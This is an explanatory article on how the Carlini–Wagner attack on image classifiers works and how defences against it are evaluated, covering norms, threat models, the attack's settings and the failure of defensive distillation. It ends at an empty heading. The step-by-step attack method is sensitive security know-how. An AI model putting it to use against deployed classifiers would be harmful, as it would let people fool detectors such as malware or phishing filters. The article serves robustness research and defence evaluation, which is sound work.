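# Evaluating Defences Against the Carlini–Wagner Attack, and Why Resisting One Attack Does Not Show General Robustness

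## Adversarial examples and the different meanings of "robust"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly tell, and got AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, to label a column of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), put the number of papers proposing defences at more than 200, and well over half of those defences worked as long as the attacker stuck to existing methods.

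The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard test of defences against adversarial examples, searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested it on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image. A defence that withstands the attack has achieved something, but how much depends on which of at least four different claims its designer means by "robust".

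### The classifier and the attacks on it

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale images and three per pixel for colour, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit too, so an attacker can ignore softmax and work on the logits directly, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does.

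An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance.

Most defences use special training, a detector, or input cleaning. Adversarial training, the best-known form of special training, generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them with their correct labels. A detector tries to recognise adversarial inputs and reject them. Input cleaning alters every picture before classification, for instance by blurring it, to try to remove whatever the attacker added.

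### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers usually measure how slight a change is with a family of measures called norms. If v is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, the p-norm of v is (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives L1, the sum of the sizes of the changes, and setting it to 2 gives L2, the straight-line length of v. At the extremes of p, L0 counts the pixels that changed, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

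The choice of norm affects which changes a defence promises to stop. Suppose an attacker changes one greyscale pixel by 0.5. The L0 size is 1, and the L1, L2 and L∞ sizes are all 0.5. If the attacker instead changes 100 pixels by 0.05 each, the L2 size is still 0.5, but L0 rises to 100, L1 rises to 5 and L∞ drops to 0.05. A promise of safety up to an L∞ size of 0.1 covers the second change but not the first.

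None of these norms measures how similar two images look to people. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged this and declined to say which norm was best. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone notices the shift, yet for most images the change is large in every norm.

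### Two ways of reporting robustness

One way to measure robustness is to fix a norm and a limit on the size of the perturbation, such as 8/255 in L∞ (eight of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image), and report robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within that limit. The other is to set no limit, look for the nearest adversarial example to each input, and report the mean or median distance. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into two corresponding families, fixed-budget and minimum-norm. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack.

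Median distance and robust accuracy summarise the same results. If an attack finds adversarial examples for five correctly classified images at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 3.0, the median distance is 0.9, and robust accuracy is 60% at a limit of 0.5 and 40% at a limit of 1. Plotting accuracy against every limit gives more information than either measure alone. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as the limit grows. An attack's success rate without a distance limit gives almost no information because, as Carlini points out, such an attack can always reach 100% by replacing the image with a picture of something else.

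Measured robustness also depends on which wrong class the tester targets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Carlini and Wagner needed a mean L2 change of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong class, 0.33 to reach one picked at random and 0.51 to reach the hardest. If one model is tested on the easiest class and another on the hardest, the second can appear three times as robust even if there is no real difference between them.

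*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines both quantities formally. The version with a fixed limit ε finds the worst loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) over all inputs within ε of each test input, then averages these losses. The distance version averages the smallest distance from each test input to any input that the model gets wrong. Both require a search over an enormous set, for a maximum in the first case and a minimum in the second. An attack approximates this search, which usually can't be carried out exactly.

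### What the attacker wants, may do and knows

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, Carlini and colleagues argue, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no restrictions could corrupt the network's own weights. Goals vary with the setting. For example, the designer of a malware filter may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless. Capabilities are usually stated as a limit on the size of the perturbation under a chosen norm, and anyone trying to refute the claim must stay within that limit. If a designer claims robustness up to an L2 size of 1.5, an adversarial example that is small in L∞ but larger than 1.5 in L2 may be worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim.

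Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge have caused more confusion. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector is present; other sections call this an oblivious attack. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead classifies attacks as white-box (full knowledge, including any defences), black-box (little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to query the model) or grey-box (in between).

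One of the ten cases shows how much a defence's success can depend on whether the attacker knows about it. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had added an extra class to a classifier of handwritten digits and trained it to assign adversarial examples to that class. It caught 98.5% of the Carlini–Wagner examples that an oblivious attacker made. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the mean L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

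Keeping the trained model secret does not protect such a defence, because adversarial examples made on one model often fool another, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported this, made adversarial examples for a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units and fed them to one with two layers of 100, which got 20.3% of them wrong. In the opposite direction the rate was only 6.6%, so transfer often fails, but random noise of a larger average size fooled neither network. An attacker who knows the design can do much better by training a close copy. For Grosse's detector, Carlini and Wagner split the training data between attacker and defender, and found that examples made on the attacker's copy fooled the defender's model 98% of the time. These examples needed changes about 4% larger than in the same experiment without a defence. Carlini and Wagner had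 already insisted in 2016 that a defence must prevent transfer, because otherwise an attacker can make examples on a model that is easy to fool and use them against the defended one.

Security evaluators assume that the attacker knows the design, a rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. The rule allows limited secrets, such as an encryption key, and Carlini and colleagues set two conditions on them: the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input qualify, but a fixed list of numbers added to the model's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner explain that they had earlier included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against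 it. They regret not having said so explicitly, and they discourage researchers from citing their earlier work in support of that threat model.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

Every input has some true distance to its nearest adversarial example. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.9, the true distance is at most 0.9, and this upper bound on robustness holds regardless of what is discovered later. A proof that no adversarial example exists within 0.3 (a certificate) gives a lower bound. If an attack finds nothing, neither bound changes. Similarly, an attack that fools a model on 30 of 100 test images shows that robust accuracy on those images is at most 70%, and a better attack can only lower this bound.

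Attacks therefore supply bounds that are, in the words of Gilmer and colleagues, "in the wrong direction" for anyone who wants reassurance. The bound may also be too loose to be useful. The 0.5% success rate against defensive distillation accurately recorded what the earlier attacks had done, but it had very little to do with whether adversarial examples existed.

Random testing is unlikely to expose rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Adversarial examples are similarly rare. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise to images of digits until people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

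A failed attack can be evidence of robustness. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the tester tried and on whether the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed.

### Four claims

A sentence such as "our model is robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack" may stand for any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The model withstood this run of the attack.
2. The model withstands this attack at any settings.
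3. The model withstands every attack that the stated threat model allows.
4. The model is secure in use.

Testing a defence at only one attack setting can make it look stronger than it is. One defence from 2016 blurs each picture before classification by averaging every three-by-three block of pixels. When Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples that only just crossed into the wrong class, blurring undid 80% of them, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence. But the attack has a setting, called confidence, for the margin by which the wrong class must win. With a higher margin, the examples were still misclassified after blurring, though they needed about three times the original distortion. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack could also give significantly different results.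 They found five programming errors, and noted that many implementations return the last adversarial example they reach even when an earlier one was closer to the original picture.

The modest gain from that threefold distortion disappears against an attacker who takes the blur into account. Averaging blocks of pixels is the same operation as adding a layer at the front of the network, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the network together. The mean distance to an adversarial example was then no greater than with no defence. Carlini compares the general problem to taking a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places and making it shift by 14 instead. The change defeats the existing method of decoding, but the cipher is as weak as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used new techniques aimed at particular defences to circumvent seven of the nine accepted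 at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Testing with the single best attack doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Carlini and colleagues note, an attack that is strongest on one model may do much worse on another.

The 2016 paper asked only that designers "at least check" whether a new defence could resist its attacks. This test is necessary but not sufficient, because a defence that falls to these attacks within its own threat model has failed, while one that resists them may still fall to an attack nobody has tried.

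Even establishing the third claim, for all changes up to some L∞ limit, would not show that a system is secure in use, because real attackers need not respect the limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. They observe that a person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and that pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture, which their viewers tolerate. The limited field evidence supports this view. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had used no optimisation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware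 Detection System* (2025) considers a similar attacker, who tries random changes and keeps the best.

Carlini and colleagues think that a model that is not robust to norm-bounded changes will almost certainly not be robust under more realistic threat models either. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise treat the norm-bounded test as a necessary condition. This seems right for the model alone but is less clear for a whole system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that companies often deploy malware classifiers on the assumption that a determined attacker can fool them, in places where few attackers have much reason to try. For most defences, the question is not yet pressing. Rando and colleagues describe even robustness to norm-bounded changes, the simplest version of the third claim, as "largely unsolved to this day".

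## How the Carlini–Wagner attack works and how to run it

The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the search for a nearby adversarial example into a function that ordinary gradient descent can minimise. A poor choice for any of the minimisation's settings can make the attack fail even when the model has adversarial examples close by. The L2 version is the main one, and the L0 and L∞ versions adapt it.

### From a constraint to a penalty

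Suppose an attacker wants a network to put the picture x into a target class t. The task is to find the change δ that

minimises ‖δ‖, subject to two conditions: the network classifies x + δ as t, and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

Gradient descent takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers some quantity fastest. It can't use the first condition as it stands, because a class label jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues had got round this by replacing the condition with a penalty for answers other than t. Carlini and Wagner kept the idea and looked for a better penalty. They wanted a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network answers t, so that the attack could minimise

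‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where the constant c sets the weight of the penalty against the size of the change. Writing Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of class i on the altered picture x′, they settled on

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. If the logits are 5, 3 and 0 and the target is the second class, f is 5 − 3 = 2. As the attack closes the gap, f falls, and it reaches 0 when the two classes tie. If the confidence κ is 0, f stops there, and the optimiser can then lower the objective only by making the change to the input smaller. If κ is 4, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 4.

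An untargeted attack uses the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. Carlini and Wagner consider this faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result.

### A worked example on two pixels

Suppose a picture has two pixels with no limits on their values, and the target class's lead over the highest-scoring other class is w·x + b, with w = (3, 4). The lead starts at −5, and changing the pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ adds 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ to it. The lead rises fastest along w, by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of L2 length. The smallest adversarial change is therefore (0.6, 0.8), which has an L2 length of 1 and brings the lead to exactly zero.

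Now run the attack with κ = 0. For a change of length s in that direction, with s no greater than 1, the attack minimises

s² + c(5 − 5s).

The slope of this expression is 2s − 5c, so the minimum is at s = 2.5c. If c is 0.3, the attack stops at a length of 0.75, where the lead is still −1.25, and reports failure. The total at that point is 0.5625 + 0.375 = 0.9375, which is lower than the total of 1 at the adversarial example, so more iterations or new starting points would lead to the same result. The attack succeeds only if c is at least 0.4. Above that value, the exact minimum stays at a length of 1, because the penalty is zero there and any further change only adds length.

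The threshold depends on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect robustness. Dividing every logit by ten changes none of the model's answers or adversarial examples. But the lead now starts at −0.5 and grows by only 0.5 per unit of length, so c must be at least 4. An attack with c fixed at 1 would succeed on the original model but fail on the rescaled one.

Requiring confidence κ raises the necessary length to (5 + κ)/5. With κ = 5 on the original scale, the length doubles to 2, and the smallest c that achieves the full margin doubles to 0.8.

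Real networks are nonlinear, and on them a very large c can lead the search to a needlessly distant example. The first steps follow the steepest drop in the penalty and put little weight on keeping the perturbation small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but found more distant examples. They therefore search for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In 70% of cases, the distance found this way was within 5% of the best distance over all values of c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

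### Why the attack uses logits

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The perturbation lengths here are larger than in their final results, so only the differences between rows matter. Each mean covers only successful attacks.

| Penalty based on | Random target: success | Mean L2 | Hardest target: success | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
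| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| The same gap, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| Target probability's shortfall from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Logarithm of the target probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| Gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| The same gap, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

A mean distance is meaningless without the success rate. The gap between probabilities has the best mean in the last column, 2.93, but that mean covers only the 18% of cases in which it succeeded, which were presumably the easy ones.

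Probabilities are a problem for the attack because softmax flattens them when one class is far ahead. If the target's logit is 14 below the leading class's, its probability is below one in a million, and raising that logit by 0.1 adds roughly a ten-millionth. If two classes are tied at 0.5, the same rise adds about 0.025. Logits change much more evenly. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along a straight line from an original picture to its adversarial example.

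No single c suits a penalty whose slope varies so much. For the attack to move away from the original picture, c must exceed one divided by the slope there. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, around the original and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the attack is therefore about a million times too large near the end, and the attack overshoots. When they used a search to set c for the penalty based on a shortfall from 0.5, its average value was a million. They give the same explanation for the longer perturbations found with cross-entropy, the penalty that earlier papers had suggested most often.

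When a network's logits are very large, the gradient of its output probabilities can be so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Defensive distillation stopped some earlier attacks this way.

### Valid pixels and new starting points

The second condition, that pixels stay between 0 and 1, disappears through a change of variable. The attack gives each pixel a free variable wᵢ and sets the pixel to

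x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is valid whatever wᵢ is, and the full objective becomes

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1)).

Clipping is a simpler way to keep pixels in range. A tester can clip them after every step, though this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum between steps. The tester can instead clip inside the objective, but then a pixel far out of range has no gradient to bring it back. Tanh is convenient, but it isn't what makes the attack strong. With the logit gap and random targets, the mean distances were 3.47 for tanh, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective.

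The tanh substitution also causes a problem for pixels of exactly 0 or 1, because they correspond to an infinite w, where tanh is flat and the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by using a scale factor slightly larger than ½. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, doesn't make this adjustment, so a pixel that starts out pure black or white never changes. On MNIST, where most of each image is black background, the attack therefore can't change most of the pixels.

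Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, a point where the value is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. Carlini and Wagner therefore run it from several random starting points, drawn from a ball around the original picture. The radius of the ball is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. They use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each variable separately. Plain gradient descent and descent with momentum gave equally good solutions but took much longer.

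### The L0 and L∞ versions

The number of changed pixels gives no gradient to follow, so the L0 attack gradually narrows the set of pixels it may change. It runs the L2 attack, estimates each pixel's contribution to the result by multiplying the pixel's change by its gradient, then resets the pixel with the lowest estimate to its original value and freezes it there. It repeats this on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but Carlini and Wagner found that it led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The method can remove no more pixels from the final set, but a smaller set may exist. Each run starts from the previous solution to save time, and Carlini's (2016) *l0_attack.py* limits gradient descent to 1,000 iterations.

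The L∞ norm penalises only the largest pixel change, so gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows past it, then does the reverse. The L∞ attack instead penalises every change larger than a threshold τ, replacing the norm with the sum of the amounts by which changes exceed τ. If every change ends up below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and repeats. Otherwise it stops.

Both attacks choose c by starting very low and doubling it until the attack succeeds.

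### The original results

Carlini and Wagner tested the three attacks in 2016 on undefended networks. One classified MNIST digits with 99.5% accuracy, and another classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 80%. The third was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 1,000 pictures from each collection. They compared their attacks with earlier ones: DeepFool, which treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary; JSMA, which picks influential pixels one pair at a time; and iterative gradient sign, which moves every pixel by a small fixed amount at each step.

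| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner, random target | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner, easiest target | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2 | DeepFool, untargeted | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner, random target | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA, better of two versions, random target | 45 | 58 | failed |
| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner, random target | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
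| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign, random target | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 |

The new attacks succeeded on every image. The earlier attacks in this table did too, except on ImageNet, where iterative gradient sign succeeded 99% of the time and JSMA could not run because its search over pairs of pixels required too much computation.

The improvement was large in L2 and L0 but small in L∞. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign did better in L∞, with a mean change of 0.0078 against 0.0092, although the paper's text describes the new attacks as making smaller changes in every case. The new attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, though none took more than a few minutes per image. On ImageNet, the L∞ attack could change an image's classification to any chosen class by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

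Testers can check their implementation against these figures. If the attack gives a mean random-target distance of 4 on a similar undefended digit classifier, it is probably set up badly.

### Settings that decide whether a run is valid

For each picture and target, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 iterations of Adam for each, a total of 200,000 steps. Attacking all nine wrong classes of a CIFAR-10 picture therefore takes 1.8 million steps. Few testers have been willing to run that many, and the defaults in published code now require much less computation. A copy of Carlini's L2 code in *l2 attack*, which other researchers adapted for a variant of the attack, tries nine values of c. The robustness benchmark Perceptron's *carlini wagner* and the attack library ARES reduce the number of iterations as well. Torchattacks does not search over c because, according to its documentation,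 the search takes too long.

| Source | Values of c tried | Iterations for each | Total steps | First c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | not fixed |
| *l2 attack* | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.001 |
| Perceptron | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.01 |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

Running fewer iterations can be harmless. In the original experiments, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of 10,000 iterations 92% of the time. But those networks were undefended, and a defence may well slow the descent. The safest check is to run the attack on a sample of pictures for several times as many iterations and see whether the distances shrink.

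A shortened search over c may find a value that works but stop before refining it, so the attack succeeds but overstates the distance. The search may also stop before c is high enough for the attack to succeed. The tester then records a failure that may not be due to the model, as in the two-pixel example at c = 0.3. A report should therefore give the range of c searched and the share of pictures on which no value worked.

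The number of steps and the learning rate have to be judged together. Adam moves each variable by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so the product of the two limits how far w can move. ARES compensates for its short runs with a learning rate of 0.2. Torchattacks uses 0.01, which lets a mid-grey pixel change by about 0.23 over 50 steps. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes a Carlini–Wagner test with a step size of 0.01 and only 10 steps, in which the number of binary searches controlled the attack's strength. If each search started afresh, as in the original method, no pixel could change by much more than 0.05, and a pixel at 0.9 could change by only about 0.02. More searches would adjust c but would not raise these limits. A model that passed such a test might still have adversarial examples just beyond them.

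Cinà and colleagues measured how much the attack's success depends on its implementation. They allowed every attack 2,000 passes through the model per picture, counting both forward passes (which compute the logits) and backward passes (which compute the gradient). On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with no limit on distance, the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of the pictures in the Foolbox library, 72.9% in Torchattacks and 61.2% in ART. Foolbox found an adversarial example for every picture, so all the failures in the other two libraries were failures of the attack. ART computes the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step, so it used up its 2,000 passes sooner. Torchattacks stopped early, after about 553 forward passes. Two likely causes of its missed pictures are its fixed c and a rule that ends the run for a whole batch of pictures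 if their combined objective has risen since the last check.

For measuring distance, κ should be 0, because any higher value deliberately makes the change larger. High values are for making examples that transfer to another model. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, made examples on one and tried them on the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, they needed κ = 40. Since κ is a difference between logits, these values do not carry over to a model whose logits have a different scale. Torchattacks keeps the closest misclassified picture from the run regardless of its margin, so a tester who raises κ there may still get back an example that only just crosses the boundary. A failed transfer is therefore hard to interpret without measuring the margin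 of the returned pictures.

Rounding matters more for this attack than for cruder ones. The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, a mean L2 change of 0.33 spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values would shift each by about 1.5 on that scale. On ImageNet, a change of 0.32 spread evenly would shift each value by about a sixth, and rounding would erase it. Carlini and Wagner round each picture and, if rounding makes the attack fail, adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again. This repair always worked in their experiments, and all their reported successes are for rounded pictures. If a threat model involves image files, the tester should round before measuring success and distance.

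The choice of target has to match the claim being tested. To test whether the model keeps giving the right answer, the tester needs to find the smallest change that produces any wrong class. An untargeted attack can do this, but it is better to run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the closest result. Random targets suit only claims about targeted attacks. The tester also needs to state how they handle images the model already gets wrong. If these count as distance 0, a model with 80% accuracy has a fifth of its distances at zero, and if they are dropped, the mean rises with no change in the model.

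A run can end without an adversarial example for some pictures. When the tester converts the distances into robust accuracy, these pictures count as robust if the model classified them correctly before the attack.

### Minimum-distance attacks in 2026

Researchers still use the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs it alongside AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. But it is no longer the most efficient way to find a nearby adversarial example. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Jérôme Rony and colleagues called it the most effective L2 attack at the time, but objected to its search over the constant c and its thousands of iterations. Their attack, DDN, doesn't use c. At each step it moves along the gradient, then sets the length of the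 change separately, making it a little shorter if the current picture fools the model and a little longer if it does not.

Cinà and colleagues compare attacks by the area under each attack's curve of accuracy against distance. They also build a combined curve from the smallest distance any attack found for each picture. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches the combined one. Over five CIFAR-10 models, DDN averaged 92.9%, the best L2 result. Averaging the published scores for the Carlini–Wagner attack in the same way gives about 82% for its best implementation and 65% for Torchattacks.

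The gap was smaller on some models. On the undefended model, the best Carlini–Wagner implementation scored 96.0% and DDN scored 98.0%. The budget also put Carlini–Wagner at a disadvantage, because 2,000 passes allow about 1,000 steps and its original settings call for 200 times as many. The comparison shows which attack to choose when computing time is limited, but it is little evidence of how close Carlini–Wagner would come to DDN with its original number of steps.

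No single attack scored 100% on average, which suggests using several together. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed number of passes among them. They choose from seven minimum-distance attacks, including DDN but not Carlini–Wagner. Starting with no attacks, a greedy procedure repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack most improves the average score per added pass. They built the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, allowing 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture. In the largest L2 combination, almost three-quarters of the passes went on random restarts and on runs aimed at particular wrong classes, both of which a tester in a hurry would be tempted to skip.

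AutoAttack reports accuracy at one limit at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at a range of limits to reconstruct its curve. At 12,000 passes, their combinations matched or beat that curve on all 13 test models in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L∞. At the single L2 limit that AutoAttack normally uses, the combinations were at least as strong on all 13 models and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. At its usual L∞ limit, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of the 13 models, by small margins, so a tester checking a claim at one L∞ limit has little reason to switch.

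The whole curve matters more when ranking defences. Using AutoAttack's own results, Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 limit on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, and 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking. They propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve, relative to a combined curve that uses the most robust model's distance for each picture. This removes the arbitrary limit, but an average over all distances can hide a weakness at the distances that matter for a given use.

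To save time, they also suggest first running the combination that needs the least compute on a new model, and rejecting the model if its curve already lies below that of an established model tested at the full budget. More passes can only lower the new model's curve. This rule helps decide where to focus effort, but it does not prove that the new model is less robust. The established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might bring it below the new model's.

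Likewise, a score of 99% means only that a combination came close to the best result of seven attacks, all of which are gradient-based and have full access to the model. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain non-differentiable steps, and they suggest adding gradient-free attacks.

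## Finding out why an attack failed

When an attack finds nothing, either the model has no adversarial example nearby or the search failed to find one. The best-known example of a failed search is defensive distillation, which almost completely stopped the attacks of the time, even though every image Carlini and Wagner later tried had an adversarial example close by. Most of the failures came from numerical rounding.

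### How defensive distillation works

Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues introduced the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It uses a constant called the temperature, T, which divides every logit before softmax. With logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i becomes

e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T)).

A temperature of 1 gives ordinary softmax, and a high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 at T = 1, but 0.341, 0.334 and 0.324 at T = 100. Training has four steps:

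1. Train a network, the teacher, with softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training pictures at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, JSMA. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients it relied on shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input. They argued that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities change more slowly, and that the network would keep this property when the temperature was set back to 1 because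 its weights stay the same. They called this argument an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

The weak point is the assumption that the logits are fixed. Training fits the logits divided by T to the labels, so a network trained at T = 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each picture and found a mean of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. When step 4 removes the division, softmax receives these large logits directly.

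Step 4 just rescales the logits, so the finished network has the same adversarial examples at temperature 1 as at temperature 100, and only the gradients of its probabilities differ.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

Suppose an ordinary network has two classes, and the correct class's logit is 5 higher than the other's. The other class has a probability of 0.0067, and raising its logit by 0.1 adds about 0.0007, which gives an attack a usable gradient. If the gap between the logits is 100 times larger, the other class's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as 0 and the correct class's as exactly 1. A small change to the picture alters neither number, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to move in.

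Carlini and Wagner found that this stopped DeepFool, the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues, and the version of JSMA that works on probabilities. A second version of JSMA works on logits, where the gradients don't vanish, but it failed too. It treats every logit as equally important, so it rejects a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel would raise another class's logit by 15. It does this even when the other class's logit is −100, so that the class has practically no probability before or after the change. Larger logits make this fault worse. A tester who switched from probabilities to logits would have seen another attack fail and could easily have taken that as confirmation that the defence worked.

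The gradients were also zero for the fast gradient sign attack, the single-step form of iterative gradient sign. Dividing the logits by T didn't help in this case, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) adds that even a simple gradient-sign attack can get past distillation if it aims at a particular wrong class. This may be because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the label vector. In an untargeted attack on the two-class network above, both vectors are (1, 0) after rounding, so the difference is zero. In a targeted attack, the label vector is (0, 1), so the difference is (1, −1) however large the logits are. The targeted attack works only if the code computes softmax and its logarithm in one operation. If the code rounds the target's probability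 to zero before taking the logarithm, the gradient is unusable.

### The break and the reply

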